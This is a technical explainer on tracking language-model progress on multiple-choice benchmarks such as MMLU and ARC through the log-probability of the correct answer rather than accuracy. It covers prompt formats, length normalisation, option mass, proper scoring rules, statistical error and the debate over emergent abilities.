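# Tracking progress on multiple-choice benchmarks by the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy

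## How a multiple-choice question is scored

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a few possible answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model has learned. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct option first. Researchers can also take the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct option on each question and average the results. Developers mostly use this second score on models that are still in training, when accuracy can stay at the level of random guessing for a long time even though the model is changing.

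On MMLU, a widely used exam with four options per question, guessing earns about 25%. If a team tests its half-trained model and gets 25%, then 26% a week later, then 25% again, the model may have learned nothing relevant to the exam, or it may have learned something but not yet enough to rank the right options first. Accuracy can't distinguish these two cases. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports MMLU accuracy near 25% at early checkpoints, while the model's predictions of ordinary English and Italian text improved steadily.

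A flat score is a problem because teams choose their data and model designs by comparing results from small trials. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that a trial may reveal little if two setups get indistinguishable scores early on. Some researchers leave out such tests. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) omits the usual form of MMLU from its main results table because every model in the comparison scored at chance. Others have tried to write better tests. E2LM Competition's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* describes a contest in which entrants received six models with snapshots from throughout training and had to design science tests whose scores rise steadily from early on.

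### Tokens, probabilities and logarithms

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands, the model computes the probability that it comes next, given the tokens so far. These probabilities sum to one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text.

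Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, and smaller probabilities give more negative numbers: ln 0.5 is −0.693, ln 0.25 is −1.386 and ln 0.01 is −4.605. These values are in nats. Base-2 logarithms give values in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Halving a probability always lowers its logarithm by 0.693 nats, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.0008 to 0.0004, so logarithms show changes in small probabilities that a rounded percentage would hide. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which helps with answers several tokens long.

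Perplexity, which fell steadily in the EngGPT2 run, is also calculated from token log-probabilities. It is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-probability of the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the text about as well as choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens would.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and a learning curve plots a score from checkpoint to checkpoint. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the parameters' starting values. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different models, so the spread between their scores shows how much of a score is due to chance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf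 and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest model in the open Pythia family has 12 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 2 × 10²² operations.

### MMLU and ARC

MMLU is one of two exams that appear often in this literature. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. The paper reports 14,079 questions in the test portion, while later papers report 14,042.

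In 2020, the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. Plotted against model size, these scores form a flat line followed by a jump. Large models have long since moved well above 25%. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such exams, reports 85.3% for Qwen2.5-72B. But small models and early checkpoints still start at about 25%.

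*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a set of 7,787 school science questions for pupils of about 8 to 13. Nearly all have four options, and a few have three or five. The Challenge part holds the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong, and the Easy part holds the other 5,197. One program used a text search, and the other counted which words tend to appear together. A question about what a barometer measures is in the Easy part because many web pages mention barometers and air pressure in one sentence. A question about which property of a mineral can be seen just by looking is in the Challenge part because no page in the search collection states that the answer is luster, and "mineral" appears unusually often beside "hardness", a wrong option. Papers normally report results on the test portions, which have 1,172 Challenge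 and 2,376 Easy questions.

### Two ways to put the question

There are two common ways to turn such a question into text for a model. In the letter format, the options appear in the prompt with labels, as they would on paper:

```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

A few solved examples, usually five, come before the question to show the model how to reply. The evaluator then compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way from the start.

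Spacing matters when recording the probability of an answer label. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each label in the list, so that the "B" beside "iron" and the "B" that should follow "Answer:" are the same token. Someone who looks up the wrong version of "B" will get a tiny probability, regardless of how well the model can answer the geology question.

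In the answer-text format the options do not appear in the prompt at all:

```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
Answer:
```

The evaluator appends "basalt" and computes the probability of that continuation, does the same for "iron", "magma" and "quartz", and takes the best-scoring text as the model's answer. The four options never appear together in the prompt. Gu and colleagues trace this method to the original GPT-3 evaluation, which got much better results with it. The method suits a model trained to continue text, but it fails on options like "none of the above", which mean nothing without the other options. Papers call the letter format the multiple-choice formulation, or MCF, and the answer-text format "cloze", "completion", CF or RC.

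The choice of format changes the score considerably. On ARC Challenge, Gu and colleagues measured 79.3% for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, in the letter format and 57.1% in the answer-text format. Weak models usually score higher in the answer-text format, since models tend to learn the letter format late in training. *IronLLM* (2026) therefore uses answer text for early diagnostics and letters for the finished model.

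### Correcting for the length of an answer

Answer text brings a problem of its own. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and the earlier tokens in view:

ln P(answer | question) = ln P(token 1 | question) + ln P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so an extra token can lower an option's total but never raise it. This gives short options an advantage. Options in ARC Challenge average 4.9 words but range from 1 to 39.

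One question in that set asks for a feature of Earth's mantle. Among the options are "contains fossil remains", which is wrong, and "has properties of both liquids and solids", which is right. Say a model gives the first a log-probability of −9.0 and the second −14.7 (invented numbers, with one token per word). On raw probability the fossils win easily. Gu and colleagues list four treatments in common use:

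| Normalisation | Formula | "contains fossil remains" | "has properties of both liquids and solids" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ln P(answer given question) | **−9.0** | −14.7 |
| Per token | the same, divided by the number of tokens (3 and 7) | −3.00 | **−2.10** |
| Per character | the same, divided by the number of characters (24 and 42, counting the leading space) | −0.375 | **−0.350** |
| Relative to unconditional probability | ln P(answer given question) − ln P(answer given only "Answer:") | +2.0 | **+6.3** |

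The last row needs a second measurement, the log-probability of the same text when the prompt contains "Answer:" but no question. In this invented example, the values are −11.0 and −21.0. Subtracting them from the log-probabilities measured with the question gives how much the question raised the log-probability of each answer. This corrects for unusual wording as well as length.

The choice among these corrections can move a model's score from below chance to well above it. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 four-option science questions where chance is 25%, Gu and colleagues found that the small model Pythia-1B scored 20.2% with no normalisation, 28.6% per character, 30.4% per token and 40.4% relative to unconditional probability. No single correction is best everywhere. Over 15 models on ARC Easy, the unconditional correction lowered average accuracy from 77.0% to 70.0%, and on MMLU the averages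 for the four methods were between 39.5% and 42.2%. Gu and colleagues' standard uses the unconditional correction for ARC Challenge and the per-character one for ARC Easy and MMLU. On yes-or-no questions, the per-character correction favours "yes" because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

A designer who controls the wording can avoid correcting for length by giving every option the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does this with options like "16-bit" and compares the summed log-probabilities without normalizing them. In the letter format, every label is a single token, so the four log-probabilities can also be compared directly.

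Bits per byte is a related measure that uses only the correct answer. It is the negative base-2 log-probability of that answer divided by the answer's length in bytes (one byte per ordinary English letter), and lower is better. The mantle answer above scores about half a bit per byte.

### One question, scored step by step

In the letter format, the correct label for the Earth's core question is B. Suppose a half-trained model gives these probabilities, again invented, for the next token after "Answer:": 0.24 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.06 to D. The remaining 0.40 goes to all the other tokens in the vocabulary, such as a line break or the word "The". p(A), p(B) and so on denote these probabilities.

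The **letter log-probability** is ln p(B) = ln 0.18 = −1.715. Here p(B) is a probability over the model's whole vocabulary, so the 0.40 that the model gave to tokens other than the answer letters lowers the score.

The **probability of the correct letter** is the same information without the logarithm: p(B) = 0.18.

The **option mass** is the total probability of all valid labels, p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D) = 0.60. It shows how well the model has learned that a letter should come next, and it does not depend on which letter is correct.

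The **option-restricted probability** is the correct letter's share of the option mass: q(B) = p(B) / option mass = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30. The other three letters have shares of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

The **Brier score** compares those four shares with a perfect answer, which would put 1 on B and 0 on the rest. It adds up the squared differences: (0 − 0.40)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (0 − 0.20)² + (0 − 0.10)² = 0.70. Scores range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

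**Accuracy** on a single question is 1 if the correct option has the highest score and 0 otherwise. Option A scores higher than B here, so accuracy is 0.

The score for a whole benchmark is an average over its questions, but papers compute that average in different ways. MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, and some papers average within each subject first and then across subjects. For one model in Gu and colleagues' tables, this gives 54.4%, while a plain average over questions gives 52.8%.

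The next table compares the example with an even guess, which puts 0.25 on each letter, and with two altered versions that leave B at 0.18. In the first, the three wrong letters split their 0.42 more evenly (0.15, 0.15 and 0.12). In the second, A stays at 0.24, C and D fall to 0.02 and 0.01, and the probability they lose goes to tokens that are not labels.

| Score | Even guess | Example | Wrong letters more even | C and D nearly gone |
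|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter log-probability | −1.386 | −1.715 | −1.715 | −1.715 |
| Probability of correct letter | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Option mass | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Option-restricted probability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.655 | 0.647 |
| Accuracy | 25% on average | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores in the first two rows depend only on the probability of the correct letter. The option-restricted probability also depends on the total probability of the wrong letters, but not on how that total is split among them. The Brier score and accuracy depend on the split too. In the fourth column, accuracy changes from wrong to right even though the model gives B the same probability as before. Every score in the table except accuracy is continuous, so a small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the score. Accuracy stays the same until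 the correct letter gains or loses the highest probability, and then it jumps.

An even guess among four options sets the chance level at 25% accuracy, or a letter log-probability of −1.386. The example is below chance on letter log-probability but above it on option-restricted probability, because 40% of its probability went to tokens that are not labels. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a letter log-probability of −10.8.

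Schaeffer and colleagues describe accuracy as computed in steps from the log-probability of the correct choice, which is first converted to a probability and then restricted to the available options. They found that the score's relationship with training compute weakens over these steps.

### Several quantities under one name

Papers often report that "continuous metrics" are smoother or more predictable than accuracy, but they do not all mean the same metric. Schaeffer and colleagues include the option-restricted probability and the Brier score, which both depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the "probability of correct choice", which is the probability of the answer's text, normalised by its length in characters. For the Earth's core question, it would be calculated from the probability of "iron" following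 the question without its options, so basalt, magma and quartz would not affect it. The paper compares this metric with answer-text accuracy, so a model at 25% in the letter format could be well above chance on both measures.

Papers also calculate bits per byte in different ways. Truong and colleagues compute it for each question and then average, so a one-word answer counts as much as a long sentence. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* divides the total bits for its whole set of arithmetic problems by the total bytes, which gives long answers more weight.

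Most of the published evidence concerns these related scores rather than the log-probability of the correct letter. Those results may not hold for the letter log-probability, because some of the scores use the text of the answer instead of its letter and some include the wrong options. The following sections therefore give the score and question format for each finding.

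## What the arithmetic says about accuracy and log-probability

Some weaknesses of accuracy and of letter log-probability follow from their definitions. Log-probability can rise for a long time before accuracy changes. It can also rise when the model has learned nothing about the subject, and it can fall while accuracy improves. Small examples with invented numbers show how each happens.

### Gains that accuracy misses

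Suppose a half-trained model has a habit of answering A. Whatever the question, it gives 0.40 to A and 0.20 to each of B, C and D (invented numbers, with nothing left for other tokens). Each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions, so the model, which always picks A, scores 25%. Its mean letter log-probability is

0.25 × ln 0.40 + 0.75 × ln 0.20 = −1.436

An even guess among four options would score −1.386. Favoring A makes the model's average score slightly lower than that, because the model loses more on the questions where A is wrong than it gains on the questions where A is right.

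Now the model learns something about every question, and 0.05 of probability moves from the wrong letters to the correct one. Where A is correct, it rises to 0.45. Where another letter is correct, that letter rises to 0.25, but A still has at least 0.35. The model goes on picking A every time and accuracy stays at exactly 25%, while the mean log-probability rises to

0.25 × ln 0.45 + 0.75 × ln 0.25 = −1.239

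If the probability comes evenly from the three wrong letters, the shift can grow to 0.15 before any other letter is as probable as A. At that point the mean log-probability is −0.937, and any further shift raises accuracy from 25% to 100%.

No real benchmark behaves like this, because its questions differ. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many sudden jumps in scores to the metric, partly because multiple-choice accuracy is a step function (it makes a separate argument for answers several tokens long). The paper's simple mathematical model produces a step, but it uses a single probability for the whole task. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, the steps for individual questions come at different times.

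The margin on a question is the probability of the correct letter minus that of the most probable wrong letter, and accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin. Suppose the margins are spread evenly between −0.30 and +0.10, so accuracy is 25%. If every margin rises by 0.01, one question in forty changes from wrong to right, and accuracy rises to 27.5%. Each question still changes abruptly, but the average over all questions rises smoothly from the start.

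Even with a threshold, accuracy therefore stays flat only if few questions have margins near zero, or if the questions that cross upwards are offset by others that cross downwards. In the example with the habit of answering A, the margins are +0.20 on a quarter of the questions and −0.20 on the rest, because the same bias acts on all of them. Margins can also be far from zero because the wrong options are very tempting, and then the model has to learn a lot before any answers change.

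Shared biases of this kind do occur in models near chance. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models on 3,132 questions about the regions of France, in the letter format with five options, so chance is 20%. With no solved examples in the prompt, Claire-7B scored 22.1% and mostly picked D, and CroissantLLM Chat scored 20.8% and mostly picked C. The base version of Gemma-4-E2B scored 44.1% and favoured A, and 38.3% of its answers would have had to change letter to match the answer key's mix of letters. Solved examples cut that figure to 11.2%, and with three of them the model's accuracy rose to 57.6%. Letter bias had probably lowered Gemma's score, though solved examples may help in other ways too. The two models near chance kept their biases and low scores even with solved examples.

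*RBCorr* (2026) also finds that larger models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than smaller versions of the same model, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that accuracy is negatively correlated with letter or position skew. A shared bias is therefore more likely to explain a flat curve in a small or early model than in a strong one.

Strong models also have more varied confidence, at least on MMLU. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) measured the option-restricted probability of the top letter for three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This probability was close to 1 for most ARC questions but varied much more widely on MMLU. The models were fully trained, so the result doesn't show how margins are distributed at an early checkpoint.

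A developer can test for letter bias by moving the correct answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model each of MMLU's 14,042 test questions four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, for a total of 56,168 examples. A model that always answers A scores 100% on the set where A is correct and 0% on the other three.

### Gains that come from learning the format

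The letter log-probability has the opposite weakness: it can improve a great deal while the model learns nothing about the subject. Since the option-restricted probability is the correct letter's probability divided by the option mass, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln p(correct letter) = ln(option mass) + ln(option-restricted probability)

For the question about Earth's core, where the option mass was 0.60 and B's share of it was 0.30, the equation becomes −1.715 = −0.511 − 1.204. The equation holds for every question, so it also holds for the averages, provided the evaluator averages the logarithms of the option mass rather than taking the logarithm of the average option mass.

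Suppose a model always splits its probability evenly among the four option letters, so the correct letter's share is fixed at 0.25. Early in training the four letters together get a probability of 0.02, and the log-probability of the correct letter is ln 0.02 + ln 0.25 = −5.30. Later they get 0.98, and it is −1.41. This improvement of 3.89 nats makes a smooth and convincing learning curve, but the model is still guessing. Going from an even guess to complete certainty on every question would add only another 1.39 nats.

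The equation also sets a ceiling on the mean letter log-probability of a model that gives the four letters the same shares on every question. Option mass can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and on a balanced answer key the best fixed shares are equal ones, which gives a maximum of −1.386. A mean above −1.386 on such a key therefore shows that the model's letter shares depend on the question or its options in a way that raises the score. A mean below −1.386 shows very little, because a model can favor the correct letter over the other three and still put much of its probability on other tokens.

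Even a score above the ceiling may not reflect knowledge of the subject, because the options can contain clues. When Song and Park masked every word of the question and left the options in place, their three models scored 32.5% on MMLU and 40.5% on ARC, compared with 60.2% and 91.4% with the question visible.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues separated the two terms by experiment in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). They tested six models, including versions of GPT-3, on 1,140 MMLU questions and measured the total probability on the valid answers. That total was about 0% when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options. Adding only the options raised it to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%. Adding the question as well raised the total by 3 points and accuracy by about 12. The options showed the models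 what kind of answer to give, and the question helped them choose among the answers.

Option mass and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Across different prompts and numbers of solved examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.84 between option mass and MMLU accuracy for both GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text. For FLAN-T5, which was further trained on instructions, the correlation was 1.00. These comparisons mix letter prompts with answer-text prompts, so they show how changing the format affects a finished model, and training may have a different effect.

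*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent case in which changes in option mass made a score unreliable. A feature of the evaluation program lm-polygraph asks a model whether its own answer is true and records the log-probability of the word "True". On 500 MMLU questions, three Qwen3 models would nearly always have written something else, usually an answer letter, and "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The log-probability of "True" separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the share of the time a right answer outscored a wrong one to 66%, where chance is 50%.

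Dividing by the option mass doesn't always work. In another test, Guo and colleagues showed the models a multiple-choice question and asked them to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models began by answering the question instead of giving a forecast. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, which left about 5 × 10⁻¹² for the five numbers combined. Rescaled to sum to one, those probabilities look like a normal forecast, but across the test such forecasts were no better than chance at ranking questions by whether a reader would get them right. They became informative only when the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply.

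Guo and colleagues treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning sign. During training, it makes sense to plot the option mass and the option-restricted log-probability as separate curves, which needs no extra computation because the evaluator already has the four letter probabilities. If the letter log-probability rises only because the option mass rises, the model is learning to answer with a letter.

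### When the two scores disagree

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team gives the same ten questions to two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint gets five right, giving the correct letter a probability of 0.5 on each, and five wrong, giving it 0.2 on each. The later one gets seven right, with 0.9 on the correct letter each time, but gives the correct letter only 0.001 on each of the other three.

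| Score | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability of correct letter | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Mean letter log-probability | −1.15 | −2.15 |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.607 | 0.608 |

The Brier scores need three further assumptions: all the probability goes to the four letters, the earlier checkpoint gives its wrong answers 0.4 each, and the later one puts the remaining 0.999 on a single wrong letter.

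The later checkpoint scores better on accuracy and mean probability, the earlier one scores better on log-probability, and their Brier scores are almost equal. Three questions cause these conflicting results. On each, the later checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, which adds −6.91 to its total log-probability, and together the three make up 97% of that total. The difference between 0.2 and 0.001 has little effect on mean probability.

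*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if events are independent, the log score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The earlier checkpoint gave the complete answer key a probability of 1 in 100,000. The later one gave it about 1 in 2 billion, because one tiny factor makes the whole product small.

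Statisticians have studied such choices since the 1950s, mostly for weather forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists the Brier and log scores as strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that, with two outcomes, this is because accuracy depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. The average probability of the correct answer is not proper.

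Suppose, for example, that the letter a model favours is correct on 70% of questions, and each of the other three is correct on 10%. The next table gives the model's expected scores if it puts a probability of 0.40, 0.70 or 0.97 on the favoured letter and splits the rest evenly among the other three.

| Probability on favoured letter | Accuracy | Mean probability | Mean log-probability | Mean Brier score |
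|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% | 0.34 | −1.124 | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.52 | −0.940 | 0.480 |
| 0.97 | 70% | 0.68 | −1.403 | 0.577 |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows. Log-probability and the Brier score are best when the model gives its favoured letter a probability of 0.70, which is how often that letter is correct. The mean probability of the correct answer keeps rising as the model becomes more confident, so a model can score higher just by being overconfident. This is a reason for caution about papers that use this measure to track progress.

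The model in the middle row is calibrated: when it gives an answer 0.70, that answer is correct 70% of the time. The model in the bottom row is overconfident, and its log-probability of −1.403 is worse than an even guess even though it gets 70% of the questions right. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to split an expected score into three parts:

expected penalty = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

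The log score's penalty is the negative log-probability. Uncertainty is the penalty for knowing only how often each letter is correct, which is 1.386 for a balanced key. Discrimination is how much the model's forecasts reduce that penalty once they are corrected for over- or underconfidence, and miscalibration is the extra penalty from leaving them uncorrected. For the bottom row, miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0.462 − 0.446 + 1.386 = 1.403 after rounding. All three rows have the same discrimination, 0.446, and differ only in calibration. So when letter log-probability falls during training, the model may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may only have become more confident than its accuracy justifies.

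Two strictly proper rules can also rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far off and get the same expected Brier score, but the 0.5 forecast gets a better expected log score (−0.693 versus −0.765). This fits the observation in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) that the log score rewards erring on the side of caution.

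Dimitriadis and colleagues give a real case from a comparison of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, and a slightly lower error rate, but its log score was infinitely bad because it had given zero probability to something that then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, thought it unacceptable for such a mistake to be unforgivable under a scoring rule. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a few probabilities like 10⁻⁸ can still dominate an average log-probability.

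When there are more than two options, the log score is the only proper scoring rule, up to equivalence, that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof of this. The log score therefore suits someone who wants a score unaffected by how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Someone who cares more about typical questions than about a few confident mistakes may prefer the Brier score, or could report the median log-probability alongside the mean.

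### How small a change each score can detect

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its authors might have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of accuracy, where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 25% accuracy, the standard error is 0.37 percentage points for MMLU's 14,042 test questions and 1.26 points for the 1,172 in ARC Challenge. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a model whose true accuracy on questions of this kind is 25% could easily score 27% on ARC Challenge. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) describe the resolution of a test as one divided by its number of questions. On MMLU that is 0.007 points, about a fiftieth of the standard error, so sampling error is the more important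 limit.

Comparing two checkpoints adds a second source of error. If the team treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.52 points on MMLU, so a rise from 25% to 26% is only about 1.9 standard errors. Miller recommends comparing the checkpoints question by question, since both answered the same questions. Suppose 4% of the answers change from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong. The net gain is still one point, but its standard error falls to 0.22 points, so the gain is clearly larger than chance would explain.

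The 56,168 examples in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* are four versions each of 14,042 questions, and a model's results on the four versions are related. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 points at chance, which could be too small or too large. Miller solves this by calculating the error from groups of related questions. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, this made the standard error three times larger.

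Continuous scores can often detect smaller changes than accuracy, because accuracy ignores how probable the model made the correct answer. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's probabilities for the correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is 1/12. Rounding each one to right or wrong triples the variance to 1/4. If every probability then rises by 0.01, mean probability and accuracy both rise by about one percentage point, but the standard error of accuracy is 1.7 times as large. Measuring the change equally well with accuracy would take three times as many questions.

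The advantage is larger when few questions are near the threshold. In the example with the habit of answering A, the probability of the correct letter rose by 0.05 on every question but accuracy didn't change, so adding questions would never have made the improvement visible in accuracy. The mean log-probability rose by 0.197 nats, and the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of only 0.046, so a hundred questions would be plenty to detect the improvement.

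Real changes vary much more from question to question. If the average gain in log-probability is 0.10 nats and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error on ARC Challenge is 0.029, less than a third of the gain. If confident mistakes push the standard deviation up to 3 nats, the standard error grows to 0.088 and the same gain is hard to tell from noise. A few very bad answers can therefore cancel the benefit of a continuous score. In the ten-question example, the later checkpoint's log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 3.1 nats, against 0.46 for the earlier one.

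A team's ability to detect a change depends on the size of the average change relative to its standard error, and the team can calculate both from the saved probabilities for each question. These standard errors account only for the choice of questions, and randomness in training adds further variation.

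## Rescoring published results: the dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 two publications drew attention to tests on which small models scored at chance and large models did much better. One introduced BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The other, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), gathered dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was MMLU, on which the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored well above chance.

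Researchers rescored the same models with other metrics to find out whether the models had changed suddenly at some size, or gradually, with the change appearing late in their accuracy scores.

### Log-likelihood beneath flat scores

The BIG-bench team, Srivastava and colleagues, were the first to observe that accuracy on a task could jump with model size while the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the right answer, did not. They suspected the metric was part of the explanation, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) recount.

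Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on six BIG-bench tasks with LaMDA, a family of Google models. Three tasks asked for written answers (arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and unscrambling words), and the other three were multiple choice. On all six, models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to random. Cross-entropy improved over the same range on every task, which suggests that the small models were making progress the ordinary scores didn't show. On the written tasks, though, the cross-entropy curve also bent at about the model size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. The written tasks still showed jumps under scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words.

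On the multiple-choice tasks, the log-probability of the right option rose as the models grew, but so did the log-probability of the wrong ones. This can happen even when the options' probabilities sum to one, because the larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers two-option questions by giving 0.99 to one option, and is right half the time. The right option's mean log-probability is (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) / 2 = −2.31, and the wrong option's is the same. A larger model that is also right half the time, but gives its choice only 0.60, averages −0.71 for both. The right option's mean log-probability has risen by 1.6 nats, while accuracy is still 50%.

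Dividing by the option mass would not remove this gain, since the option mass is 1 throughout. The larger model has only become less overconfident. A gap in log-probability between the right and wrong options would be better evidence of learning, and Wei and colleagues found that this gap appeared at a certain model size, in the same range where accuracy rose substantially. So for these three tasks, the smooth improvement below that size is weak evidence of hidden progress. One of the tasks, on logical arguments, has just 32 questions, so the standard error of its accuracy can be almost 9 percentage points.

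### How a smooth loss can produce a jump

The 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues made a set of predictions based on the suspicion about metrics. It defines emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable, and proposes that both properties come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. Using too few test questions or plotting too few large models can add to the effect.

The argument starts from the finding that a model's average loss per token tends to fall as a power law in the number of parameters, N. With constants c > 0 and α < 0,

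loss per token = (N / c)^α

probability of one correct token = exp(−loss per token)

If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be correct, and errors are roughly independent, then

accuracy ≈ (probability of one correct token)^L

The paper's alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of L tokens, this is approximately L × (1 − probability of one correct token). The table gives an example for a five-token answer, with invented constants under which the loss halves each time model size quadruples.

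| Relative model size | Loss per token | Probability of one correct token | Accuracy on five tokens | Expected edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.14 | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.37 | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.61 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 64 | 0.250 | 0.78 | 29% | 1.1 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 54% | 0.6 |

The edit distance falls by about one token at each of the first three steps, while accuracy appears to be zero at the first two points and then rises quickly. The smallest model answers about one in 22,000 questions correctly, so it would score 0% on an ordinary test.

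None of this applies directly to the letter format, where the answer is a single token, so L is 1 and raising the probability to the power L leaves it unchanged. For multiple choice, the paper relies on its separate step-function argument, which needs the extra assumption that many questions cross the threshold together.

### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and vision

The arithmetic tests used the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose suddenly with model size, while edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. After generating more test questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the smallest model was above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically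 as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that exact-match scoring produced the arithmetic jump. But edit distance has a weakness similar to that of the letter log-probability. It counts missing and extra tokens, so a model that learns only to reply with a number of the right length will improve its score without learning to add.

For BIG-bench the paper began with published results. It used a score for how jumpy a curve is:

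emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The emergence score is negative if the model with the lowest result is larger than the model with the highest. Accuracies of 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45% for five successive model sizes give a score of 4, while accuracies of 25, 25, 26, 25 and 45% give 20.

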